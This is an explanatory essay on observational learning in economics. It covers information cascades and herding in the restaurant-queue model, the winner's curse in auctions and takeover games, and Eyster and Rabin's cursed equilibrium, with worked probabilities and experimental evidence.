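# Cursed equilibrium and naive herding: how people misread the private information behind others' choices

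## Rational learning from others' choices: the theory of 1992 to 2000

Observational learning means inferring something about the world from other people's choices, without seeing the evidence behind them. Employers take a gap in an applicant's work history as a sign that other employers said no, and patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them did. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys these cases and many others. A choice reveals something about what the chooser knew, but it is hard to work out how much, and people can go wrong in two ways. They may infer too little from what others do, or they may treat each choice as fresh evidence when the chooser was also copying, and so count the same evidence several times. The benchmark for both mistakes is the theory of how fully rational people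 learn from one another, which economists built between 1992 and 2000.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the standard illustration. A hundred people arrive one at a time at two neighboring restaurants, A and B. Each has some evidence of her own about which is better and sees where the people before her went. Everyone starts out thinking it 51% likely that A is better. Ninety-nine of the hundred have evidence for B, but the one person with evidence for A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner infers that the first had evidence for A. Her own evidence for B is equally good, so the two cancel, and she goes to A because she initially thought it slightly more likely to be better. She would have gone there whatever her own evidence, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did. All hundred people eat at A, although their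 combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

Everyone in this queue reasons well. The second diner does what is best for herself, but the ninety-eight people behind her cannot learn her evidence from her choice. If she had acted on that evidence, the third diner would have gone to B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee called this harm to later people the herd externality.

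### Signals, odds and equilibrium

The formal theory has few ingredients. There is an unknown state, here which restaurant is better. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence about the state that only she sees, and the signals are independent of one another given the state. The public belief is the belief a person holds after seeing earlier choices and before using her own signal. She then has to combine the two. Bayes' rule, the law of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of one state divided by that of the other:

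odds on A after the signal = public odds on A × P(signal if A is better) / P(signal if B is better)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so independent evidence adds up on the log-odds scale:

log odds after the signal = public log odds + log [P(signal if A is better) / P(signal if B is better)]

A diner who wants the better meal chooses A if the sum is above zero and B if it is below.

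Suppose that signals are right two times in three. A signal for A is then twice as likely when A is better (2/3) as when B is (1/3), so it doubles the odds on A, and a signal for B halves them. In base-2 logarithms, each signal adds 1 to the log odds or subtracts 1. Three signals for A and one for B add up to +2, which means odds of 4 to 1 on A, or an 80% belief that A is better.

To infer another person's signal from that person's choice, a diner has to know how the person decides. The theory assumes that she does by using Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which everyone makes the choice that is best for her, given correct beliefs about how others' choices depend on their information. Diners have no reason to bluff, since where the next person eats doesn't affect their own meals. The equilibrium assumption ensures that they infer correctly. The third diner knows that the second saw the first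 diner's choice, and knows what the second would have done with either signal, so she infers no more from the second diner's choice than it reveals.

### The binary model, choice by choice

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently reached similar conclusions. Its simplest model has two states that start out equally likely, two choices and two possible signals. In the example here, signals are right two times in three and, as in Banerjee's model, a person who is exactly indifferent follows her own signal.

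The first diner has only her signal and follows it. If she goes to A, everyone behind her knows that her signal was for A, and the public log odds are +1.

The second diner adds her own signal to the sum, and her choice reveals which signal she had. If it is for A, the sum is +2 and she goes to A. If it is for B, the sum is 0, so she is indifferent and follows her signal to B.

If one of the first two diners went to A and the other to B, the log odds are back at 0 and the third diner is in the same position as the first. If both went to A, the log odds are +2 and the third diner's signal doesn't affect the choice, because even a signal for B lowers the log odds only to +1, which leaves a 67% chance that A is better.

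| Lead of A over B | Public odds on A | Public belief in A | Belief in A after a signal for A | Belief in A after a signal for B | Choice after a signal for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 33% | B |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 80% | 50% | B (indifferent) |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 89% | 67% | A |

The third diner goes to A whichever signal she gets, so the fourth learns nothing from her choice and also faces public log odds of +2. The same holds for every later diner. This is an information cascade, in which the public belief is so strong that people make the same choice whatever their own signals are. The public belief stays at 80% however many people choose A. Eyster and Rabin (2010) note that a rational observer who sees a hundred people in a row enter A infers no more than two signals in its favor.

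The chance that a cascade is wrong follows from taking the diners in pairs. Let q be the probability that a signal is right. Starting from a tie, the next two signals are both right with probability q², both wrong with probability (1−q)², and split otherwise, and a split restores the tie. Only the pairs that agree start a cascade, so

P(wrong cascade) = (1−q)² / (q² + (1−q)²)

With q = 2/3, the chance that a cascade is wrong is (1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9), or one in five. Cascades also begin quickly. Each pair agrees with probability 5/9, so a cascade begins after 3.6 diners on average, and the chance that none has begun after ten diners is under 2%. Weaker signals make more cascades wrong, about 40% if q is 55%.

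A diner who relied only on her own signal would be right 67% of the time. In the cascade she is right 80% of the time, so watching others does help her. But if the signals themselves were public, late diners would get arbitrarily close to certainty, by the law of large numbers. Observing choices closes only 40% of the gap between 67% and certainty. The share is smaller under the tie rule in the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, in which indifferent people toss a coin. The second diner then sometimes goes to A with a signal for B, so two choices of A are weaker evidence. They still start a cascade, and the chance that it is wrong rises from one in five to two in seven. Observing choices then closes only a seventh of the gap.

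The order in which signals arrive can determine which restaurant everyone chooses. If the first four signals are for A, A, B and B, everyone goes to A, but if the same four arrive as B, B, A and A, everyone goes to B. A better-informed first diner can also make a cascade more likely to be wrong. Suppose everyone knows that the first diner's signal is right 70% of the time and everyone else's 67%. The second diner then copies the first whatever her own signal is, so the cascade depends only on the first diner's signal and is wrong 30% of the time instead of 20%. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such first movers fashion leaders. Their survey mentions that judges of the ancient Sanhedrin, the high court described in the Talmud, voted in inverse order of seniority, which keeps the senior judges from starting a cascade.

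Cascades are also fragile. Suppose that after a thousand people have gone to A, a newspaper publishes one report in favor of B, exactly as reliable as a diner's signal. The public log odds fall from +2 to +1. The next diner with a signal for B is indifferent again and goes to B, because the thousand choices conveyed no more information than two signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues saw this fragility as the theory's main attraction in 1992, because it could explain fashions that spread everywhere and then collapse over a small piece of news. Explanations based on social sanctions or a taste for conforming imply instead that behavior becomes harder to shift as more people join in.

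Banerjee drew a different practical lesson, which was that people who don't yet know their places in the queue might all agree to keep the first few choosers from seeing one another's choices. Suppose the first eleven diners choose this way. The twelfth, who sees all eleven choices, could follow the majority and be wrong about 12% of the time, compared with 20% for a cascade. Some of the eleven would be worse off because they couldn't learn from the diners before them.

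Rational herds cannot be both frequently wrong and highly confident, because rational people are right, on average, as often as they expect to be. The people in the cascade are 80% confident, and the cascade is wrong one time in five. Eyster and Rabin stress that if rational people settle on the worse restaurant 40% of the time, their average confidence cannot be above 60%.

### Why coarse choices matter

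All this depends on how little a choice reveals. A diner who is 51% sure that restaurant A is better makes the same choice as one who is 99% sure. While one restaurant's lead is below two, a diner's choice still shows which of the two signals she received. Once the lead reaches two, she chooses the same restaurant whichever signal she has, so others can't infer her signal from her choice.

Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, examined when richer choices remove the problem. In the leading case, each diner names a number a between 0 and 1. Her loss is the squared distance between that number and the state, which is 1 if A is better and 0 if B is. If she assigns probability μ to A being better, her expected loss is μ(1−a)² + (1−μ)a², which is smallest at a = μ, so she does best by naming her exact belief. The next person can then infer her signal by comparing her number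 with the public belief.

Suppose five diners receive the signals A, A, B, B, B in that order. If they can only choose between restaurants A and B, all five go to A, and their choices don't reveal the last three signals. If each diner instead states the probability that A is better, they say 67%, 80%, 67%, 50% and 33%, and the sixth person can infer all five signals. Because every signal becomes public, beliefs converge to the truth.

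*On the role of responsiveness in rational herds* (Ali, 2018) shows that preventing cascades requires the best choice to change whenever the belief changes, a property Ali calls responsiveness. A continuous range of choices does not guarantee this. Suppose the same game forbids numbers below 5%. The range is still continuous, but everyone whose belief in A is under 5% now gives the same answer. If signals are right two times in three, learning stops once B leads by six signals, when there is still a one in 65 chance that A is better. A further signal for A would raise the belief only to 3%, so everyone answers 5% from then on.

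Wrong herds form in the same way in Banerjee's formal model, even though it has a continuum of options. Exactly one option pays, and a near miss earns nothing, so a person gains nothing by moving her choice slightly towards her signal. She either copies a predecessor exactly or follows her own signal.

Adding a few options can even make learning worse. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues keep the squared loss but allow only a few evenly spaced numbers, with signals that are right 70% of the time. If the only options are 0 and 1, the first person follows her signal, at an expected loss of 0.3, and the second learns what it was. If ½ is added, the first person chooses it whichever signal she has, because its expected loss is only 0.25. Her choice then reveals nothing about her signal, and the same is true of everyone after her, so they all choose ½ forever. Five options are much better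 than three, but when signals are right only 51% of the time, going from three options to 49 brings no improvement.

### Strong signals, and herds without cascades

The other way to avoid a cascade is to have stronger signals. When signals are right two times in three, a cascade is possible because no single signal can shift the log odds by more than one unit. Signals are called bounded if none can shift the log odds by more than some ceiling M. Once the public log odds pass M in either direction, no individual's signal can reverse them. Signals are unbounded if arbitrarily strong ones sometimes occur, however rarely. For example, let a signal be a number s between 0 and 1, with density 2s if A is better and 2−2s if B is better. It multiplies the odds on A by s/(1−s), which is 99 for a signal of 0.99 and grows without limit as s approaches 1.

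Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, analyzed general signals. They showed that when everyone has the same preferences and signals are unbounded, people eventually learn the truth, even with only two choices. Suppose the public belief settled short of certainty. Each new diner would then have a roughly constant chance of getting a signal strong enough to make her go against the crowd, and that chance would be greater if the crowd were wrong. Each choice would therefore be informative, and an endless series of them would push the public belief to certainty, so it could not have settled earlier. The probability that rational people become certain of a falsehood is also zero. A wrong crowd at restaurant A lasts only until someone arrives with overwhelming evidence for B, and the people behind her infer from her choice that she had such evidence.

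This work also distinguished herds from cascades, which the binary model does not separate. In a herd, everyone makes the same choice from some point on, whether or not their signals could still have changed their choices. A cascade requires that their signals could not have. Every lasting cascade in the binary model is also a herd, but a herd need not be a cascade. Smith and Sørensen (1996) wrote in the abstract of an earlier version, *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, "Cascades might never arise, even though herds must."

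One of their examples can be worked out by hand. Let the signal s again lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely if B is better and with density ½ + s if A is better. The strongest signal for B halves the odds on A, so a cascade on A would need public odds of at least 2 to 1. The public odds start at 1, and each choice of A moves them from x to ¾x + ½. They rise to 1.25, then 1.44, then 1.58, closing a quarter of the remaining distance to 2 each time. They never reach 2, so no cascade starts, and every diner would still choose B if her signal favored it strongly enough. After ten choices of A the public odds are 1.94, and a single choice of B would then drop them to just under 1, slightly below where they started.

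However, the chance of such a break shrinks so fast that one may never happen. Even if B is better, the probability that every diner from the first onwards goes to A is about 17%. The crowd is then wrong forever, and an outsider could not distinguish its behaviour from a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue in their survey that no data could distinguish a world where extremely strong signals are very rare from one where they do not exist, and that the choice between bounded and unbounded signals is therefore largely a matter of convenience.

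The favorable result for strong signals also depends on shared tastes. Smith and Sørensen found that when people want different things, learning can also stop in another way. Observers can no longer tell whether a choice reflects evidence or preference, and beliefs may settle where people of each type keep splitting between the two options and no one can learn anything decisive from the history of choices.

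### How much a planner can do

Learning the truth eventually is a weak guarantee, because it may take a very long time. With unbounded signals, the number of people who choose wrongly is finite with probability one, but its expected value can be infinite because rare wrong herds may last extremely long. In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) call learning efficient when the expected number of wrong choices is finite, a criterion Rosenberg and Vieille introduced in 2019. Efficiency depends on how often very strong signals occur. Suppose that, for small x, the chance that a signal alone would lead its owner to assign A a probability below x is proportional to x^α. Learning is then efficient if α is below 1 and inefficient otherwise. The unbounded signals described above, with densities 2s and 2−2s, have α equal to 1, so the expected number of bad meals is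 infinite.

Brandl and colleagues ask whether a benevolent planner could fix this. The planner sees all past choices, decides how much of that history each new person learns, and can offer her a bonus for picking one of the two options. For signals with α of 1 or more, no disclosure policy restores efficiency, even if the planner also has a bonus budget of any finite size. To succeed, the planner must offer infinitely many people bonuses close to the full value of a correct choice.

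The planner faces the same problem that arose with Banerjee's second diner. The more accurate the information a person receives about the past, the less her choice depends on her own signal, and the less her successors learn from her. If the planner tells her little, her choice is informative but more often wrong. A bonus for going against the crowd keeps people responsive to their signals. But when someone declines the bonus and joins the crowd, belief in the crowd's option strengthens, so the next bonus has to be larger. The difficulty lies in people's incentives, because a planner who could dictate how people respond to their signals would not face it.

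Despite the budget this requires, Brandl and colleagues prove that the planner's total expected spending can be arbitrarily small. The planner need only offer the bonus for the unpopular option, and only when the public belief is already extreme, when few people take it up. Withholding information can also help, even if it doesn't achieve full efficiency. In one of their examples, almost all signals are right two times in three, but a very rare signal reveals the right choice. If the second person sees the first person's choice, she copies it, and about a third of herds start out wrong. Hiding the first choice from her alone reduces that share to 7 in 27.

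In cursed equilibrium, a model from 2005, a diner wholly or partly neglects the link between what others do and what they know. In naive inference, a model from 2010, she does infer information from other people's choices but ignores that those people may have been copying others, so she treats the hundredth person to enter A as just as much evidence as the first.

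## From the winner's curse to cursed equilibrium, 1985 to 2005

The evidence that led to cursed equilibrium came from auctions and takeover bids. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little from offshore drilling rights bought at auction. A tract holds the same oil whoever drills it, but each company relies on its own experts' estimate of how much there is. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company that wins is usually one whose experts were too optimistic. A company that bids close to its own estimate therefore tends to overpay for the tracts it wins, a problem known as the winner's curse.

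A bidder can avoid the winner's curse by asking what the tract would be worth if she won. Winning means her rivals bid less, which suggests their estimates were lower than hers, so she should lower her own estimate before deciding what to bid. Economists call this a common-value auction because the tract is worth the same to everyone, although nobody knows how much.

Many economists doubted that large companies would keep making such a mistake, and records of real auctions could not show whether they did. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, give the example of offshore oil leases, whose winners lost money on average when seven or more companies had bid for the tract. The companies may have ignored what winning implied, or they may have expected fewer rivals. Laboratory experiments remove this ambiguity because the experimenter knows what the object is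 worth and what information each bidder has.

### The takeover game

The simplest of these experiments has one buyer and one seller. In *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, Samuelson and Bazerman (1984) asked people to imagine making an offer for another company, the target. Under its present managers, the target is worth between $0 and $100 a share, with every value equally likely. Only the target knows this value. Whatever this value is, the shares would be worth 50% more under the buyer's management. The buyer makes one offer, and the target accepts if the offer is at least as high as the shares' current value.

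Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, describes how most people approach the problem. The shares are worth $50 on average to the target and so $75 to the buyer, which suggests that any price between $50 and $75 will leave both sides better off. But suppose that the buyer offers $60. The target accepts only if the shares are worth $60 or less to it, so the shares that change hands are worth $30 on average to the target and $45 to the buyer, who has paid $60 for them. The same thing happens at every price. If the target accepts an offer of B, its shares are worth B/2 on average under the old managers and ¾B under the new ones, and the buyer loses a quarter of what she paid. Since the target accepts with probability B/100,

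expected profit = (B/100) × (¾B − B) = −B²/400

An offer of $60 loses $9 on average, and the best offer is zero, even though a sale would always create value.

Samuelson and Bazerman put the problem to 123 people with no money at stake and to 66 who could win or lose money. In both groups over 90% made a positive offer, and most offers were between $50 and $75. Thaler reports a later experiment in which 69 business students at Northwestern University played 20 rounds for money and learned the value of the company after each one. Five worked out, after eight rounds on average, that they should offer a dollar or less, and the other 64 showed no sign of learning.

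In another version of this game, buyers should make an offer. The shares are always worth $30 more to the buyer than to the target, and the best offer is $30. The target accepts it 30% of the time, and the shares it then sells are worth $45 to the buyer on average. Samuelson and Bazerman concluded that people act as if the other side had the same information as they do, even after the experimenter has told them otherwise.

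Holt and Sherman (1994) kept the 50% gain but changed the range of values, and showed that the same mistake can make people offer too little. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, compared the average offers in this experiment with the best offer and with the offer of a buyer who doesn't realize that the seller's decision depends on the value.

| Treatment | Value to the seller | Best offer | Offer of a buyer who ignores the seller's information | Average offer |
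|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's curse | 1.5 to 6 | 3 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| No curse | 1 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.03 |
| Loser's curse | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

In the loser's-curse treatment, an offer of 1 buys every company. The companies are worth an average of 0.75 to their sellers and 1.125 to the buyer, so the buyer makes an average profit of 0.125. If she offers 0.81, she pays less, but the best companies refuse and her expected profit falls to about 0.107. She doesn't see that a higher offer would bring in better companies. In their survey, Kagel and Levin count this experiment as evidence against the idea that people overbid because they enjoy winning, since enjoying winning would not make them bid too little.

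### Overbidding in the laboratory

Bazerman and Samuelson ran the first laboratory test of the winner's curse in an auction, published in 1983 as *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*. They auctioned jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8, to business students at Boston University. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The result left room for doubt because a few very high bids had a large effect on the average and the students got no feedback between auctions.

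Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, gave their subjects practice and controlled what they knew. A computer picked the value of an imaginary object at random, and each bidder received a private estimate that was equally likely to fall anywhere within ε dollars of that value. The highest bidder won and paid her bid. With n bidders, the highest estimate is too high by ε(n−1)/(n+1) on average, which is 0.6ε with four bidders and 0.75ε with seven. To break even, a bidder has to bid at least that far below her estimate, so she should bid further below it when she has more rivals.

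In groups of three or four, experienced subjects made $4.32 per auction, compared with $7.48 in the Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In groups of six or seven, they lost $0.54 per auction, compared with a profit of $4.82 in equilibrium. Beginners did much worse. Kagel and Levin's survey describes a set of auctions in which beginners lost $2.57 per auction over the first nine rounds, and 40% went bankrupt. Managers from the construction industry, who bid for contracts as part of their work, did no better than students.

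Hansen and Lott (1991) objected that reckless bidding might have been rational, because a bidder could lose no more than the small balance in her account. Kagel and Levin replied with simulations in which a balance of $4.50 was enough to make reckless bidding unprofitable. Of their 50 actual bidders, 48 had always had at least that much. Lind and Plott (1991) also found a winner's curse when subjects had a steady income from other auctions and had agreed to work off any debts by photocopying and running errands.

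Lind and Plott also noticed that although bidders lost money, their bids were closer to the rational equilibrium than to the bids of someone who ignored the winner's curse completely. In their survey, Kagel and Levin suggest that bidders make some allowance for what winning implies, but not enough. They cite an early version of Eyster and Rabin's paper as a formal model of this.

### Cursed equilibrium

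In a cursed equilibrium, players know how often others take each action, as they do in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but they underestimate how much those actions depend on private information.

Eyster and Rabin illustrate this with a used car whose price is fixed at $1,000. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a peach, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the seller knows which it is. The buyer and seller simultaneously say whether they want to trade. The seller will sell only a lemon, so a rational buyer declines.

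Across both kinds of car, the seller agrees to sell half the time. This is the seller's average strategy. A fully cursed buyer thinks that the seller follows it whatever the car is like, and so sells half of all peaches and half of all lemons. A partly cursed buyer has a belief between this one and the truth. Her cursedness, χ, is a number from 0 to 1 and measures the weight she gives to the average strategy:

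believed chance that the seller of a lemon agrees = χ × ½ + (1−χ) × 1 = 1 − χ/2

believed chance that the seller of a peach agrees = χ × ½ + (1−χ) × 0 = χ/2

Since lemons and peaches are equally common, she also thinks that a car she buys will be a peach with probability χ/2. She therefore values the car at 3,000 × χ/2 = 1,500χ dollars, and wants to buy it for $1,000 if χ is above 2/3. At χ = 0.8, for example, she values the car at $1,200 and buys it, but the car she gets is always a lemon.

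The general definition covers any number of players. Each player has a type, which is her private information. Let p(t) be the probability she assigns to the other players having types t, given her own type, and let σ(a | t) be the probability that players with those types take actions a. The average strategy is

σ̄(a) = Σ p(t) × σ(a | t), summed over all t

A player with cursedness χ believes that players with types t take actions a with probability

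χ × σ̄(a) + (1−χ) × σ(a | t)

In a χ-cursed equilibrium, each player chooses what is best for her given this belief. If χ is 0, this is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium. If χ is 1, each player thinks that the other players' actions do not depend on their private information.

The player correctly forecasts how often others take each action, whatever χ is. Averaging her belief over the possible types gives χ × σ̄(a) + (1−χ) × σ̄(a), which equals σ̄(a). The car buyer, for example, knows that half of all sellers agree to sell but is wrong about which half. Eyster and Rabin suggested that full cursedness could survive among bidders who study the bids in past auctions but never find out what the objects were worth. These bidders would learn how much people bid but not how bids depend on estimates. Eyster and Rabin doubted that a similar explanation could be found for values of χ between 0 and 1,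 which they defended mainly as a simple way to fit data.

### What a cursed player infers

Lemma 1 of the paper turns the definition into a statement about learning. Suppose that a player sees the others take actions a and asks how likely it is that their types are t. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies p(t) by the probability she thinks types t would take those actions, and divides by the overall probability of the actions, which is σ̄(a):

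belief in t after a = p(t) × [χ × σ̄(a) + (1−χ) × σ(a | t)] / σ̄(a)

= (1−χ) × [p(t) × σ(a | t) / σ̄(a)] + χ × p(t)

The expression in the last pair of square brackets is the belief of a rational observer who knows how the others' actions depend on their types. The p(t) at the end is what the player believed from her own signal, before she saw anyone act. So

cursed belief = (1−χ) × Bayesian posterior + χ × belief from own signal alone

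The cursed player moves from her own view towards the rational one, but stops a fraction χ short of it.

Eyster and Rabin prove that cursed equilibria exist by rewriting players' mistaken beliefs as altered payoffs. A player with cursedness χ behaves exactly like a rational player whose payoff is (1−χ) times the true payoff plus χ times the average payoff over the other players' types. The car buyer acts as if a lemon were worth (1−χ) × 0 + χ × 1,500. The cursed equilibria of the original game are therefore the Bayesian Nash equilibria of the game with altered payoffs. Games with finitely many players, types and actions always have a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so they also have a cursed equilibrium for every χ.

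Cursedness makes no difference to the equilibrium in games where learning the other players' types would not change anyone's expected payoff from any combination of actions. One example is an auction in which each bidder knows what the object is worth to her. She needs to predict what others will bid but not why, and a cursed bidder predicts those bids correctly. In a common-value auction, by contrast, a rival's estimate would change her view of what the object is worth. Cursedness also makes no difference if everyone acts the same way whatever they know, because their actions are then unrelated to their information.

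Where the link does matter, cursedness can make people trade when rational people would not. Suppose three states of the world are equally likely. Ann knows whether it is state 1, and Bob knows whether it is state 3. They can make a bet in which Ann pays Bob $1 in state 1 and 20 cents in state 2, and Bob pays Ann $1 in state 3. Ann refuses in state 1 and Bob refuses in state 3, so the bet can take place only in state 2, where Ann loses. A rational Ann sees this and always refuses. A cursed Ann who knows it isn't state 1 thinks Bob might also accept in state 3, and she takes the bet if χ is above 1/3. Eyster and Rabin thought this matched the common intuition that people speculate against each other even when theory says they shouldn't, but they knew of no experiment that had tested it.

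### Cursed diners in the restaurant queue

Eyster and Rabin did not apply their formula to herding in 2005, but it is easy to work out what it implies for the queue outside restaurants A and B. Signals are again right two times in three, and the third diner has seen two people go to A, each of whom would have gone to B with the opposite signal. The third diner's own signal is for B. On that signal alone she would give A a probability of 1/3. The two choices outweigh it, and the Bayesian posterior is 2/3. Her cursed belief is

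(1−χ) × 2/3 + χ × 1/3 = 2/3 − χ/3

This is above one half only if χ is below 1/2. A more cursed diner goes to B, and her choice still reveals her signal. After a long run of such choices, the Bayesian posterior approaches 1 and her belief in A approaches (1−χ) + χ/3, or 1 − 2χ/3. If χ is above 3/4, this limit is below one half, and she goes to B however long the run is.

| Revealing choices of A | Bayesian belief in A after a signal for B | χ below which she follows the others to A |
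|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 89% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | Approaches 100% | 0.75 |

If everyone's χ is below 1/2, people choose exactly as in the rational model, and only their confidence differs. At χ = 0.3, the third diner is 57% sure of A instead of 67%. With signals of this strength, an experiment that records only choices would not detect χ below 1/2.

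If everyone's χ is 0.6, a cascade doesn't start until one restaurant leads by three, instead of two. A diner who goes to B when A leads by two makes a mistake, since A is more likely to be better, but her choice gives useful evidence to everyone behind her. The chance that the cascade is wrong falls from one in five to one in nine. Some neglect of other people's information can make later diners better off, because it offsets the herd externality that Banerjee described. This benefit disappears when χ is above 3/4. Everyone then follows her own signal, as a fully cursed diner would, and is right only 67% of the time, however long the queue is.

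The limit of 3/4 exists because the formula puts weight χ on the possibility that the whole record of choices is uninformative. If a partly cursed diner instead discounted each choice separately, enough choices would always persuade her.

### How well one parameter fits

Eyster and Rabin looked for the value of χ that best fitted the data from several existing experiments.

| Experiment | Best-fitting χ |
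|---|---|
| Two-bidder auctions, inexperienced subjects | 1.48 |
| Two-bidder auctions, experienced subjects | 0.63 |
| Kagel and Levin's auctions, three bidders | 1.63 |
| Kagel and Levin's auctions, four to seven bidders | 0.41 to 0.64 |
| Unanimous juries of three | −0.17 |
| Unanimous juries of six | 0.32 |

Values of χ outside the range from 0 to 1 have no meaning as degrees of cursedness and show that something else affected behavior. A model with an extra parameter can always fit at least as well as one without it, so the best-fitting values alone prove little. Eyster and Rabin make the stronger point that any fixed χ between 0 and 0.6 fits better than χ = 0 in every experiment they analyzed, except for one condition in one of them.

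The two-bidder auctions come from Avery and Kagel (1997). Each bidder sees a number between 1 and 4, and the object is worth the sum of the two numbers. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. In the rational equilibrium a bidder offers twice her own number x, because if she only just wins, her rival's number is the same as hers. A fully cursed bidder thinks that winning tells her nothing about her rival's number, so she adds its average, 2.5, to her own. In general,

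bid = (2−χ) × x + 2.5χ

Cursed bidders therefore bid too much when their numbers are low and too little when they are high. At x = 1.5, for example, the rational bid is 3 and the fully cursed bid is 4, while at x = 3.5 the rational bid is 7 and the fully cursed bid is 6. The best-fitting line for the experienced subjects' bids was 2.02 + 1.31x, which lies between the rational line, 2x, and the fully cursed line, 2.5 + x. For the inexperienced subjects it was 2.95 + 1.00x. This slope matches full cursedness, but the bids are too high overall, and some subjects bid more than the object could have been worth.

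The experiment also counts against overconfidence in one's own estimate as an explanation for overbidding, because each bidder knows her half of the value exactly. Random errors don't explain the pattern either. In quantal response equilibrium, players err at random, make costly errors less often, and correctly allow for others' errors. Bidders with any given number should then bid both above and below their best bid, but actual bids were mostly too high for low numbers and too low for high ones. Eyster and Rabin accept that the bids also fit a tendency to bid near the middle of the possible range. That tendency would not explain other common-value auctions, in which people bid too much whatever their estimates.

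Cursedness also explains why Kagel and Levin's subjects made money in small groups and lost it in large ones. For most estimates x, the cursed bid in these auctions is close to

bid = x − ε + χε(n−2)/n

If χ = 1/2 and ε = $18, the winner among four bidders bids $13.50 below her estimate. That estimate is on average $10.80 too high, so she makes $2.70. With seven bidders, the winner bids only $11.57 below an estimate that is on average $13.50 too high, so she loses $1.93. Kagel and Levin had seen more aggressive bidding against more rivals as a sign of the winner's curse. In the formula, the same degree of cursedness produces both results, and Eyster and Rabin found no tendency for χ to rise with the number of bidders. With three bidders, the formula implies a profit even at χ = 1. The three-bidder groups did make a profit, but they bid more than fully cursed bidders would.

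The takeover game supports the model less well. A fully cursed buyer thinks the shares are worth $75 to her on average whatever she offers, and she knows that an offer of B succeeds with probability B/100. Her perceived profit is (B/100) × (75 − B), which is highest at B = $37.50. Partial cursedness lowers the offer, to $30 at χ = 1/2, but most people offered between $50 and $75. Holt and Sherman's subjects also made larger errors than full cursedness implies, both when they offered too much and when they offered too little. Samuelson and Bazerman's explanation, that buyers imagine a target that knows no more than they do, may fit better. Such a target would refuse any offer below $50, so the buyer would offer a little more than that. She would misjudge how often targets accept low offers, an error that cursed equilibrium rules out.

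The jury experiment by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave mixed results. Each juror received a signal that was right 70% of the time, and the jury convicted only if everyone voted guilty. A juror's vote therefore matters only if all the others vote guilty, which is itself evidence of guilt. For this reason, jurors with a signal of innocence sometimes vote guilty in the rational equilibrium. A fully cursed juror with that signal never does, because she ignores what the other votes would reveal. In juries of six, 48% of jurors with a signal of innocence voted guilty, below the rational equilibrium's 65%, as cursedness implies. In juries of three, 36% did, above the equilibrium's 31%, contrary to cursedness. Eyster and Rabin concluded that these data alone gave cursedness little support.

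Clearer evidence came from an experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), in which sellers could reveal or hide the value of an object but could not lie about it. Rational buyers assume the worst about a hidden value, so every seller with something better than the worst object should reveal it. Sellers hid the values of 85 of the 240 objects. These 85 were worth 31 cents on average, but the winning bids averaged 39 cents. Cursed buyers overbid in this way because they think sellers of good objects sometimes hide the value too. Even in groups that had played more than ten rounds, buyers paid 27 cents on average for such objects, which were worth 23. All twelve buyers had an estimated χ of about 0.6 or more, but half the estimates were well above 1. People also tend to overbid in auctions of this kind when they know exactly what the object is worth to them, so cursedness was probably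 not the only cause.

*The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) reports an experiment comparing ordinary common-value auctions with auctions in which bidders are uncertain about a probability instead of a value. The two are strategically equivalent, so cursed equilibrium with a given χ predicts the same overbidding in both. Subjects overbid substantially in the common-value auctions, but their bids in the other auctions were consistent with the rational equilibrium. The paper attributes the difference to how subjects estimated the object's worth, not to how they bid given an estimate. Some of the overbidding that χ measures in common-value auctions may therefore come from something other than cursedness.

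### The limits of the 2005 model

Eyster and Rabin pointed out several weaknesses in their own model. The definition works only if every type of player has the same actions available, since otherwise a cursed player would expect people to do things they cannot do. Cursed players may also expect others to act foolishly. In the takeover game, a cursed buyer makes a positive offer even if both sides know that the company is worth less to her than to its present owners. Eyster and Rabin thought this somewhat unlikely and suggested that a better model would have players realize that others rarely do things that are clearly bad for themselves.

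Eyster and Rabin were more troubled by how the model treats games in which people move one after another. A cursed player underestimates how other people's actions depend on their types, but she fully understands how those actions depend on earlier moves that they saw and she didn't. For example, a diner may see where the second person in the queue went but not where the first did. In the model, she neglects the link between the second person's choice and that person's signal, but understands perfectly how the choice depended on what the first person did. They found this psychologically wrong. It also makes the predictions depend on how the game is written down. If a theorist describes a private signal as the move of an imaginary extra player, which only one person sees, the neglect of that signal disappears.

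They also suspected that people are less cursed about actions they have seen. In a sealed-bid auction, a bidder has to imagine that her rivals have bid less than she has, and then work out what that would imply. In an English auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left, she watches her rivals drop out. Levin, Kagel and Richard (1996) found that English auctions brought in less money than sealed-bid ones, the opposite of what both the rational and the cursed equilibrium imply. Eyster and Rabin thought bidders might understand their rivals' information better after seeing them drop out. Diners in a queue also see what others choose, so estimates of χ from sealed-bid auctions may overstate how much diners neglect the information behind those choices.

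## Do people follow others too little? Cascade experiments from 1997 to 2026

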